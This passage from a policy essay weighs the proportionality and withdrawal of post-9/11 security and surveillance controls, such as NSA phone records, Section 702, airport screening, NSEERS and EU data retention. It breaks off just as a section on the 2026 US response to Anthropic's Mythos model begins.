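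The executive kept the temporary pipeline orders in force by renewing them itself, without needing a vote, as it had with Bush's surveillance programme after 9/11. But this similarity is only weak evidence for the ratchet thesis, because ransomware is still a serious threat and the requirements became more flexible over time.

CIRCIA also limits how agencies may reuse the reports. They may use them for cybersecurity, to prosecute crimes connected with the incident, and to respond to a few grave dangers, such as a threat to someone's life. Congress can add purposes later, as it did with Section 702, but it would have to amend the law before an agency could use the reports for, say, tax investigations.

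## Were the controls proportionate?

How long a control lasts is a poor guide to whether it was worth having. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere weigh what such measures achieve against how much they restrict people's rights, while economists compare the benefits with the financial cost. Both approaches require evidence of whether the measure works, which governments have seldom tried very hard to gather for the controls they adopted after 9/11.

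### The legal test, applied to telephone records

*Proportionality* is the requirement that a measure serve a legitimate aim, help achieve it, restrict no more than needed, and bring benefits that outweigh its harm to rights. Judges normally apply these four tests in order, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful. The usual British wording comes from Lord Reed's opinion in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had cut an Iranian bank off from London's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the order down because ministers could not justify singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk.

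American courts don't generally use this test, and the Second Circuit ruled against the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015 without deciding whether the program justified the loss of privacy. The four steps are still useful for considering that question.

The programme clearly had a legitimate aim. According to the oversight board's overview, reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the government wanted to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects.

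It is much less clear that the records helped. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. The government linked only about a dozen of those cases to the telephone records. The board's members, who had security clearances and received classified briefings, examined these cases one by one. Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying* quotes them as finding no threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". They also knew of no case in which it had directly helped uncover a previously unknown plot, according to an extract on FreeGovInfo, a site about government documents.

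The closest thing to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

A court might still let the programme past this step, because judges usually ask only for a rational connection between the measure and its aim. A complete set of call records could in principle reveal an unknown accomplice. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from its view of the programme's value. Cook thought the majority put too much weight on foiled plots. Investigators could also use the records to rule people out, check information from other sources, and decide which leads to follow first. These benefits are real, but they are hard to measure, and almost any large database would offer most of them.

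The programme does worse on the third step, whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Investigators who suspected a particular number could already demand its records from the phone company. The government said this was slower and that companies might not keep records long enough. But the board found that the bulk records mostly repeated what the FBI had already learned in other ways, so the extra speed and history had made little difference.

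The final step is to compare the remaining benefit with the harm. A government database held the call records of nearly every phone user in the country for five years, and a list of calls can reveal an illness, an affair or a journalist's source. The only benefit the government could point to was the case of one man who sent money abroad. Even someone who cares little about privacy would probably want more benefit than that.

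### What the smaller programme achieved

The two-hop programme that replaced bulk collection under the USA FREEDOM Act allows a partial check on the third step. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the programme still gave the NSA 151 million records in 2016 and 434 million in 2018, and that the 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. Some of the records were duplicates.

The smaller programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and the NSA kept finding errors in the data after repairing earlier ones. The programme led to 15 intelligence reports, or roughly $7 million per report. The FBI told PCLOB that only two of the 15 contained information it didn't already have. Agents looked into a person after one of those reports but took no further action, while the other led to a new investigation.

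The board's members partly blamed the poor results on changes in technology since the programme began. A programme built around phone calls presumably becomes less useful as suspects move to messaging apps. That is a fair excuse for the NSA's engineers, but it also means the agency kept running the programme after the problem had changed. The results don't prove that the earlier bulk collection was just as useless, since analysts then had far more records to search. Still, the 2014 review examined that programme directly and found almost no benefit.

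### The value of Section 702

The same board reached a very different conclusion about Section 702. In a second report in July 2014, it counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 material first led investigators to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 more in which the material supported an existing investigation. This makes the board's finding on telephone records more convincing, because it was evidently able and willing to recognise a useful programme.

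The board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023. Lawfare reported that all five members thought Congress should renew it, because collecting foreigners' messages produced valuable intelligence, and that all five wanted major reforms. They disagreed about most other things, and two members refused to join the main report, which the other three wrote. One disagreement was over the value of searching the collected messages for Americans. The majority said they had seen little justification for the nearly five million such searches that the FBI ran between 2019 and 2022.

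In April 2026 the board's staff took a more favourable view of those searches. PCLOB says it learned of several threats to lives and critical infrastructure that agencies averted partly because of the searches. It gives no count in the public version, though Congress received a classified one. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, described the report as a strong case for renewal.

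Critics objected that this was hardly the same board. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the result "a BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A federal court had ruled the dismissals unlawful, but in April 2026 the government's appeal was still waiting on a related Supreme Court case, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Williams's support for the searches was not new, since she had also refused to join the majority in 2023.

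Section 702 probably passes the first two steps of the test easily. It also poses less danger to political opponents than its size suggests. In 2014 the board concluded unanimously that the programme would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because agencies may not target Americans or deliberately collect messages they know to be purely domestic. The searches are the weak point. The FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve them, and many may have been made to warn victims of hacking. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the searches pass the third step, that is, whether requiring a judge's approval would have achieved the same results with less intrusion.

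### How many attacks would justify the money

A *break-even analysis* is a calculation of how many attacks a measure must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs. It is useful when nobody knows how likely an attack is, because the analyst can still ask what someone would have to believe for the spending to make sense.

Suppose a measure costs C each year, each successful attack causes a loss of L, and the measure prevents any given attack with probability R. If terrorists make N attempts a year, the measure saves N × L × R. It breaks even when this equals C, so the number of attempts it needs to face is:

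N = C / (L × R)

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this to the growth in American spending after 9/11. They put C at $75 billion a year: $50 billion in extra federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. They set L at $100 million, which they consider high for a small attack such as the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010, and R at 0.45. Dividing $75 billion by $45 million (L times R) gives about 1,667 attempts a year.

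Mueller and Stewart assumed the figure of 0.45. They supposed that out of every 100 attempts, pre-9/11 security and a more alert public would stop 50, the new spending would stop another 45, and five would succeed. They meant this to be generous to the government. On these assumptions, the new measures have to stop 750 attacks a year, since 750 attacks at $100 million each cost $75 billion. That is 45 percent of the 1,667 attacks they sometimes imply the measures have to stop, but still about two a day.

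| Loss from one attack | Example | Attempts needed | Attacks the new spending must stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Times Square, if the bomb had worked | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper limit for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | 0.83 a year | One every 2.7 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in central Manhattan | One every 30 years | One every 67 years |

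The last column uses only C and L, so a reader who distrusts the guess about R can ignore that guess. For an attack on the scale of 9/11, the claim that the spending was worthwhile then becomes doubtful rather than absurd. Spending $75 billion a year would be worthwhile if it prevented another 9/11 every two years and eight months. Few people now believe that al-Qaeda could have attacked that often, but many officials in 2001 believed it could attack roughly that often. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that he and every security expert had expected dozens of such attacks.

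Mueller and Stewart's cost estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out private security spending, insurance premiums, passengers' lost time and the drag on the economy from extra taxes and regulation. Adding the items in their table for 2009 brings the total to $132 billion and the number of attempts to about 2,930. They also left out the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) measures the benefits of counterterrorism in lives saved rather than attacks prevented. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had valued each life saved at about $15 million. At that value, the $72 billion the federal government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 9/11. The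 institute favours smaller government and published several of Mueller's studies, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

The $75 billion covers everything from baggage scanners to police overtime, so none of this shows that any particular measure is a waste. The department could have done the same calculation for each measure but mostly didn't. Mueller and Stewart found no cost-benefit study of the full-body scanners it began installing at airports in 2010, which cost $1.2 billion a year, although congressional auditors had asked for one. When the department ranked possible targets, it often scored the damage an attack could do out of 80 and the likelihood of an attack out of 20. Because it added these scores instead of multiplying them, a large building that no terrorist would ever attack could outrank a smaller one that somebody was certain to bomb.

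### Studies of airport security

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) looked for every serious evaluation of a counterterrorism measure. They did the review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that collects evidence on social policies. Of more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, seven were good enough to use. Most of these compared the number of attacks before and after a policy change, allowing for existing trends.

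The best evidence concerned the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. They reduced hijackings by an average of 6.3 per period, which in most of the studies was three months. Other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-taking, rose by 6.8, possibly because terrorists switched methods. Combining all the results on metal detectors gave a net fall of about one attack, with a margin of error from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0.

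This result should be treated with caution. Several of the studies came from the same small group of economists, used overlapping data and measured time differently. The reviewers offered the averages only as an illustration. Terrorism was also changing quickly in the 1970s for other reasons, and counting attacks gives a hijacked airliner the same weight as a small bomb. The evidence is old, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, notes that the review covers no airport measure adopted since 2001. The review included no study of mass surveillance.

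ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past TSA officers in 67 of 70 tests. A checkpoint may still deter a terrorist who doesn't know how often it fails, but this result makes it hard to credit the searches themselves with much protection.

Airport security can also cause deaths if it leads people to drive instead of fly, since driving is far more dangerous. Airports began checking all luggage for explosives at different times in 2002, and *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), by the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, compares those that had started with those that had not. The checks cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had little effect. The economists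 roughly estimate that people who drove to avoid the luggage checks accounted for about 130 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

Over a year, that rate would produce about 520 deaths, close to the 500 that Mueller and Stewart use. The same number may not have died every year afterwards, because the delays were new in 2002 and many travellers have since got used to them. The drop in passengers is better established than the number of deaths, since the estimate of deaths depends on how many of the missing passengers drove and how far.

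Deaths caused by fear of flying are separate from those caused by the new screening, though writers often combine them. *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), another paper by the same economists, estimated that Americans' reaction to the attacks led to 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in total by the end of 2003. Most of the new screening did not exist in late 2001, so fear probably explains nearly all the early deaths. The total includes some people who were avoiding the queues, and Mueller and Stewart sensibly exclude it from their estimate of the cost of security. Visible security might even have prevented some road deaths, if it reassured people enough to fly again.

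### Whether surveillance stopped people reading

Surveillance may also discourage people from legal activities. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He tracked the monthly readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Edward Snowden's disclosures came roughly halfway through this period, in June 2013.

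Readership of Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects fell by about 20 percent after the June 2013 disclosures, and by more on some of Penney's estimates. It had been rising before then and went into a longer decline afterward. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop, which makes a general fall in Wikipedia use a less likely explanation. Penney's data left out visits from phones, but the shift to phones should have affected the other articles too.

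Interest in terrorism may still have faded by coincidence that summer. The study also doesn't show what the missing readers were thinking, or whether they looked up the same things elsewhere. It can't separate the effect of the revelations about telephone records from the rest, because the newspapers revealed several programmes at once. Still, the study seems to be good evidence that some people avoided reading about a matter of public importance because they thought the government might be watching.

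A defender of the programmes could reply that Snowden caused this harm by revealing them, because people can't change their behaviour in response to surveillance they don't know about. But a government that relied on this argument would be saying that its programme was acceptable only while voters didn't know about it, and few programmes this large stay secret forever.

### Deterrence, secrecy and extreme losses

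Supporters of these measures have good reason to object that a list of foiled plots misses some of the benefit, since a terrorist deterred by airport security leaves no trace. Mueller and Stewart answer that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 9/11 had succeeded, the deaths would have fallen far short of the 3,000 or more a year that they think would justify the effort. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because deterred plots are never exposed. Their estimate of 0.45 does, because it covers attacks that security deters as well as attacks it stops. Deterrence would have to prevent hundreds of attacks a year to justify the whole budget.

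Researchers could measure how well metal detectors deterred hijackings because hijackings had been so common. Attacks on the scale of 9/11 are too rare for researchers to measure deterrence in the same way, and probably always will be.

Outsiders may underrate a programme because agencies can't publish successes that would reveal a source, but this defence is weaker than it once was. In 2014 the board saw the secret evidence on telephone records, and it was no better than the public evidence. The government also badly needed a good example after Snowden's disclosures, and the cases it produced did not hold up. The defence is stronger for Section 702, where people with access to the secret evidence have consistently been impressed.

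The hardest objection to answer is that an attack could cause an extreme loss. A nuclear bomb in Manhattan might cost $5 trillion. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $50 billion, and cutting it by 45 percent saves $22.5 billion, well short of the $75 billion spent. If the chance is 5 percent, the saving is $112.5 billion, which exceeds the spending. The break-even point is about 3.3 percent, and data on past bombings can't show whether the actual chance is higher or lower.

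Insurers provide one outside estimate of the risk of attack. In 2009 they typically charged $9,541 a year for terrorism cover on a building worth $303 million. Mueller and Stewart calculate from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a building at less than one in 30,000. But the federal government had promised to cover part of any very large loss, so the premium probably leaves out much of the extreme risk that matters here.

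Their better reply is that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend the money on preventing nuclear bombs. Guarding fissile material would help with that, but making passengers take off their shoes at airports would not. Officials who justify any measure by pointing to the worst case ought to be able to explain how the measure would affect that case.

### Should courts defer to the executive?

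When the evidence is this poor, someone has to decide without it. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that in an emergency this should be the executive, and that judges and legislators should mostly stay out of its way. They start from the idea that once a government has adopted every measure that improves security or liberty without reducing the other, it can get more security only by giving up some liberty. They see no reason to think that governments strike this balance worse in emergencies than at other times. They think judges would probably do worse, because judges know less about the threat and act slowly. Judges can also cause deaths by wrongly blocking a measure, as well as needless loss of freedom by wrongly approving one.

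Posner and Vermeule's argument is stronger than it may sound to people who dislike the policies it defends. In October 2001, nobody outside the government could have said how many more hijackers were in the country. They also claim only that judges would not improve officials' decisions on average, not that officials always get them right.

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that people who handle emergencies for a living rely heavily on rules. Hospital staff follow fixed procedures when a patient is dying because they know that panic and haste cause mistakes. Requiring officials to explain their decisions to an outsider can help prevent the same kind of mistakes. Jeremy Waldron had argued in *Security and Liberty* (2003) that the people who gain security are often not the ones who lose liberty. A majority may think the no-fly list strikes an excellent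 balance when almost everyone wrongly placed on it belongs to a minority.

The telephone records programme also fits badly with the idea of a trade-off. It took away a good deal of privacy and added almost no security, so the country lost very little by ending it. Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that officials had no way of knowing this in 2001. That excuse is much weaker for 2006, when the surveillance court approved the collection, and weaker still for each of the seven years that followed. Deference may be right for the first few weeks but wrong once a programme has run for years, because by then the government has had time to find out whether it works.

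The executive's better information doesn't settle the matter either, because the oversight board saw the same secrets as the agencies and disagreed with them. Posner and Vermeule might count this as a success for their side, since the board is part of the executive branch and it, rather than judges, first studied the programme's results closely. But a president can remove such a board's members, as Trump did in 2025, while he can't remove judges.

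### Cheap measures, expensive ones and untested ones

Studies of single measures are more useful to a government than verdicts on the whole budget. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared two measures. Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they could be expected to save, well below what American regulators usually accept. Air marshals, who travel armed on some flights, cost about $180 million per life. Both figures depend on guesses about how far each measure reduces the risk of another 9/11, but the gap is so large that only very large errors in those guesses would change which measure costs less per life saved.

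Merging the terrorist watchlists was probably proportionate too, since it was cheap and directly fixed the failure that let two known suspects board. There is much less evidence that what officials later built on the merged list was proportionate. They have not published anything that would let outsiders estimate how many attacks the no-fly list has prevented. Evidence is also lacking for the rules that make banks identify their customers. Banks file millions of reports a year, but that number measures effort. To establish the reports' value, investigators would need to show how many cases would have failed without them.

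Cyber reporting rules are newer, and the evidence on them is even thinner. For the pipeline orders, TSA's estimates imply paperwork costs of roughly $9 million a year across about 100 operators. At an illustrative $100 million per serious shutdown, orders that prevented 45 percent of shutdowns would cover those costs if one were attempted every five years. But nobody has published the cost of the security measures themselves or shown how many attacks they stopped.

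CISA estimated that its draft reporting rule would cost about $2.6 billion over eleven years. This is roughly a quarter of the worldwide damage that the White House attributed to NotPetya, so the rule would not need to prevent much damage to be worthwhile. Whether it would prevent any depends on how quickly CISA can turn one company's report into a warning that another company acts on. No company has yet been required to report under the law, so the rule's effect cannot be measured.

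The closest evidence comes from state laws that require companies to tell customers when hackers have stolen their data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used differences in when states adopted these laws to estimate their effect, and found that they cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent. This modest benefit may not carry over to CISA's rule, because the state laws work partly by embarrassing companies publicly and letting customers protect themselves, while reports to CISA are confidential.

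## Which controls were withdrawn, and why

Of six well-known controls that were withdrawn, officials dropped only one, a registration scheme for visitors from mainly Muslim countries, after concluding that it was of little use. The other five ended because companies, voters, judges or members of Congress objected, and in most cases something similar survived.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

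For decades US export law treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a kind of weapon. In the early 1990s companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers to try possible values.

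At home, the Clinton administration tried to keep access to encrypted phone calls. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. Few people bought the chip, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to other plans for storing keys.

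The export controls lasted until January 2000, when new rules let companies sell ordinary products abroad with encryption keys of any length after a technical review. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the change to both court rulings and executive action. In the main ruling, in May 1999, a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. Software companies had also complained for years that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption. It is hard to tell whether the court case or the companies' complaints mattered more.

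These controls came from the Cold War, not from a sudden shock, so their withdrawal is weak evidence about emergency powers. The months after 9/11 are better evidence. Within days of the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea in October 2001. By then banks and online shops depended on strong encryption, and even the attacks did not bring the old policy back.

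### Total Information Awareness

In early 2002 DARPA, the agency that had set up CERT, began a research programme called Total Information Awareness to find signs of terrorist planning by searching many kinds of records, such as travel bookings and purchases. It was led by John Poindexter, a former national security adviser who had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair before an appeals court overturned the convictions. After an outcry in the press, Congress restricted the programme in February 2003 and passed a law that September closing Poindexter's office. But the law let agencies continue some of the work in secret, for use against foreigners.

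Two main parts of Total Information Awareness moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at the NSA's headquarters, according to an article quoted in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006). The prototype meant to connect all the other tools was renamed Basketball, and the software to help analysts anticipate attacks was renamed Topsail. In *TIA Lives On* (2006), Shane Harris found that a Defense Department document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original 2002 contract. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004.

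At a February 2006 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked intelligence chiefs whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies, according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, would answer only in closed session.

Congress did restrict the surviving tools by law to use on foreigners. But while legislators were closing a research project that DARPA had announced publicly, the NSA was already collecting Americans' call records under President Bush's secret order. The DARPA project may have been easier to stop because it was public, though it was the less dangerous of the two.

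### The registration of visitors from mainly Muslim countries

The National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS) began in September 2002 and eventually covered men and boys aged 16 or over from 25 countries, almost all of them Muslim-majority. They had to give fingerprints, photographs and personal details when they arrived, report again after about 30 days and then every year, and register when they left. Men already in the country had to report to immigration offices. More than 80,000 did, and the government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them.

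The Department of Homeland Security dropped the special registration scheme's automatic 30-day and yearly reports in December 2003 and stopped using the scheme in April 2011. DHS's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016) explains that officers were typing in data that automated systems already captured. The department's inspector general had reported in 2012 that border officers saw little value in the registrations and that the database often malfunctioned.

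The government did not repeal the regulations until 23 December 2016. Eurasia Review's *Alien Registration Requirements*, a reprinted congressional analysis, calls them a "turnkey" system because the executive could have restarted registration by publishing a notice. The repeal came four weeks before Donald Trump took office, and Kris Kobach, one of his advisers, had recently proposed reviving the scheme. Wadhia's *Understanding the Final Rule Ending NSEERS* credits nearly 15 years of work by Muslim, Arab and South Asian organisations. Redundancy explains the 2011 suspension well, but these organisations' campaign and Trump's election probably better explain the repeal, since officials had left the unused rules alone for five years.

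Withdrawing NSEERS ended an unfair way of choosing whom to watch, but surveillance increased under the much larger system that replaced it. In 2002, border officers did not photograph or fingerprint most temporary visitors. By 2016 they did both to nearly all of them, whatever their nationality, and the department also used the database for law enforcement, intelligence and background checks.

Removing the NSEERS regulations left in place an older legal basis for registration, a law that goes back to 1940. A new registration duty began under that law in April 2025. It requires unregistered foreigners of any nationality to submit their details and, in most cases, fingerprints. The Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2026) cites the government's estimate that 2.2 to 3.2 million people may be affected, and notes that an appeal against the rule was pending in August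 2026. The rule followed an executive order on immigration, not an attack, although DHS's *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026) lists identifying known or suspected terrorists among the rule's benefits.

### Europe's data retention law

In March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive, which required private companies to collect and hold communications records in bulk. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* describes how phone and internet companies had to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, for between six months and two years.

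The EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive on 8 April 2014. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, the court held that keeping everyone's communications data without distinction interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection. But the judgment did not automatically cancel member states' laws implementing the directive. Britain passed a replacement law in four days that July.

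Germany has had no compulsory data retention in force since 2010, and Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general duty to retain data for criminal investigations. Belgium passed a new law each time judges struck one down. Its third and current law requires retention only in selected areas, but *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026), written by staff of digital rights groups, says the selection criteria cover almost the whole country.

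In 2020 the Court allowed general retention when a state faces a genuine threat to its national security, and France and Denmark have in effect made this exception permanent. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) notes that France's highest courts accepted this approach, though scholars disagree about whether it respects the EU ruling.

The Court may now relax its rules. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of its advisers, found the Belgian law unlawful but suggested that general retention could be acceptable for other purposes too. CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) sets out his main condition, that companies keep different kinds of data separate enough that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by late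 November. Berthélémy and Lund object that he would weaken the standard because governments refuse to follow it. Their concern about incentives is reasonable, but judges also have good reason to revisit rules that force companies to hold several overlapping sets of the same data.

A new EU data retention law is possible but uncertain. The European Commission suggested it might propose one by the end of June 2026, but in July it still had not published its assessment of the options, and at least one influential government had doubts. The evidence for retention is also thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that police could not say in 2020 how many cases had depended on retained data. They also describe a 2026 study of 11 countries that found crime fell a year or more after retention laws began, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more offenders.

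### Britain's identity cards

British ministers proposed a national identity card in the year after 9/11, and Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. Ministers said the cards would help against terrorism, fraud and illegal working. The Act created a central register of personal details and fingerprints, which worried many opponents more than the card did.

By the 2010 election the government had issued only about 15,000 cards, at £30 each. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both promised to scrap the scheme, and their coalition's first bill was to repeal it. The bill became law that December. Cardholders got no refund, and officials destroyed the register's hard drives in February 2011.

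The withdrawal of Britain's identity cards is the nearest of the six cases to a full reversal, though biometric permits for foreign residents, introduced in 2008, stayed. Timing probably helped, because British voters went to the polls when hardly anyone had a card, whereas American officials began enforcing REAL ID only after most travellers had a suitable one. The idea returned without a new attack in September 2025, when the British government announced a compulsory digital identity for people proving their right to work. It dropped the compulsion four months later.

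### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2007 to stop terrorists stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near towns. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit from September 2026, says the programme classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Those facilities had to meet 18 standards, from fences to computer security, and have the government check workers with access to sensitive areas against the terrorist watchlist.

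HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reports that Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two years. Senator Rand Paul, who later held up the cyber information-sharing law, opposed a quick Senate vote on 26 July. The Senate left for its summer break without passing the bill, and the programme lapsed on 28 July. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul's complaint that the rules kept new firms out of the industry and duplicated other programmes. Auditors had found some overlap with six of the eight programmes they compared, but also gaps.

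The companies that bore the cost mostly wanted to keep the rules, as did CISA, the agency that ran them. Four months after the lapse, Murray (2023) wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among the roughly 36,000 workers it had been unable to vet. Her own figures make that doubtful. The vetting had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since it began in 2015, or about one every nine months at a steady rate. She may still be right if matches became more frequent as the programme grew.

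Only voluntary help with security remains, and CISA has cut back on that too. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have workers vetted voluntarily. CISA did not agree, even though its officials call the lack of vetting a significant risk. As of June 2026, they had not assessed how the lapse had affected security.

### Comparing withdrawn and lasting controls

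The table follows each withdrawn control with a lasting one that did a broadly similar job. For example, it pairs encryption controls with secret searches because the Clinton administration proposed such searches in 1999 partly to get at encrypted data. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Control | Outcome | Organised opponents who bore the cost | Court ruled against it | Agency depended on it | Substitute ready |
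| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption controls and the Clipper chip | Withdrawn by 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Secret searches | Lasting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total Information Awareness | Withdrawn 2003 | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Fusion centres | Lasting | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| NSEERS | Suspended 2011, removed 2016 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No-fly list | Lasting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
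| EU Data Retention Directive | Annulled 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank customer identification | Lasting | No | No | Yes | No |
| British identity cards | Repealed 2010 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| REAL ID | Lasting | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Chemical plant standards | Lapsed 2023 | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Pipeline security orders | Lasting | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Organised opposition only partly explains which controls were withdrawn. Four of the withdrawn controls faced opponents who bore the cost, but so did three of the lasting ones. Pipeline companies used their influence to get better rules, and American states delayed REAL ID for years. Opponents seem to need an ally who can stop the measure, such as a party about to enter government. The chemical programme faced almost no organised opposition from the companies it regulated, but one senator was able to stop it when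 time was short.

The European directive is the only control that courts clearly ended, and many governments then restored the powers they had lost. An American appeals court upheld NSEERS in 2008, and rulings on the no-fly list improved the appeals process without ending the list. Courts may therefore be better at changing how a control works than at removing it.

The withdrawn and lasting controls differ most clearly in whether an agency depended on them. Three of the withdrawn controls had no agency that relied on them, while every lasting control had one that did, at least in part. This fits Robert Higgs's point about people who build careers inside a new system. But agencies also hire staff and come to rely on a control because it lasts, so the dependence may be a result of the control's survival rather than its cause. Controls may also be easier to drop when they are new. Congress stopped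 Total Information Awareness within two years, and Britain repealed identity cards before most people had one.

Four of the withdrawn controls had a ready substitute, as did two of the lasting ones. A substitute makes withdrawal more likely but also less meaningful. Officials could easily give up NSEERS because they had begun fingerprinting nearly everyone, so Higgs would hardly count its withdrawal against his thesis. The withdrawals involving encryption, identity cards and chemical plants are better counterexamples, because governments gave up something they could not fully replace.

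### How much twelve cases can show

These differences could easily be due to chance. Six of the twelve controls had a ready substitute. If substitutes made no difference, at least four of those six would still fall in the withdrawn group about 28 percent of the time. Similarly, if having a dependent agency made no difference, all three controls without one would fall in that group about 9 percent of the time. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they assume that the ratings are right and the cases are a random sample.

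The cases are not a random sample. Writers remember the Clipper chip and NSEERS because people fought over them, so the sample probably exaggerates the importance of opposition. It omits controls that agencies dropped quietly and minor ones that remain in force unnoticed. Changing a few cases would also change the results. Counting the lapse of Section 702 as a withdrawal would weaken the explanation based on agencies, since the NSA relied heavily on it. Adding the end of the shoe rule would strengthen the explanation based on substitutes, and adding the narrowing of computer crime law would make courts appear more important.

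Researchers could avoid much of this problem by listing every control one government adopted in the year after a shock, then following them all for two decades. The list would still omit secret measures.

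## How the US government responded to the AI alarms of 2026

The alarm that led the US government to restrict AI models in 2026 began in April, when Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities that could also help hackers. Mythos was a *frontier model*, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time, and Anthropic at first let only a select group use it. Although the announcement concerned what the model could do rather than harm it had done, it opened a policy window. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the government's later measures to the announcement.

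| Date in 2026 | What happened | Power used | Did companies have to comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
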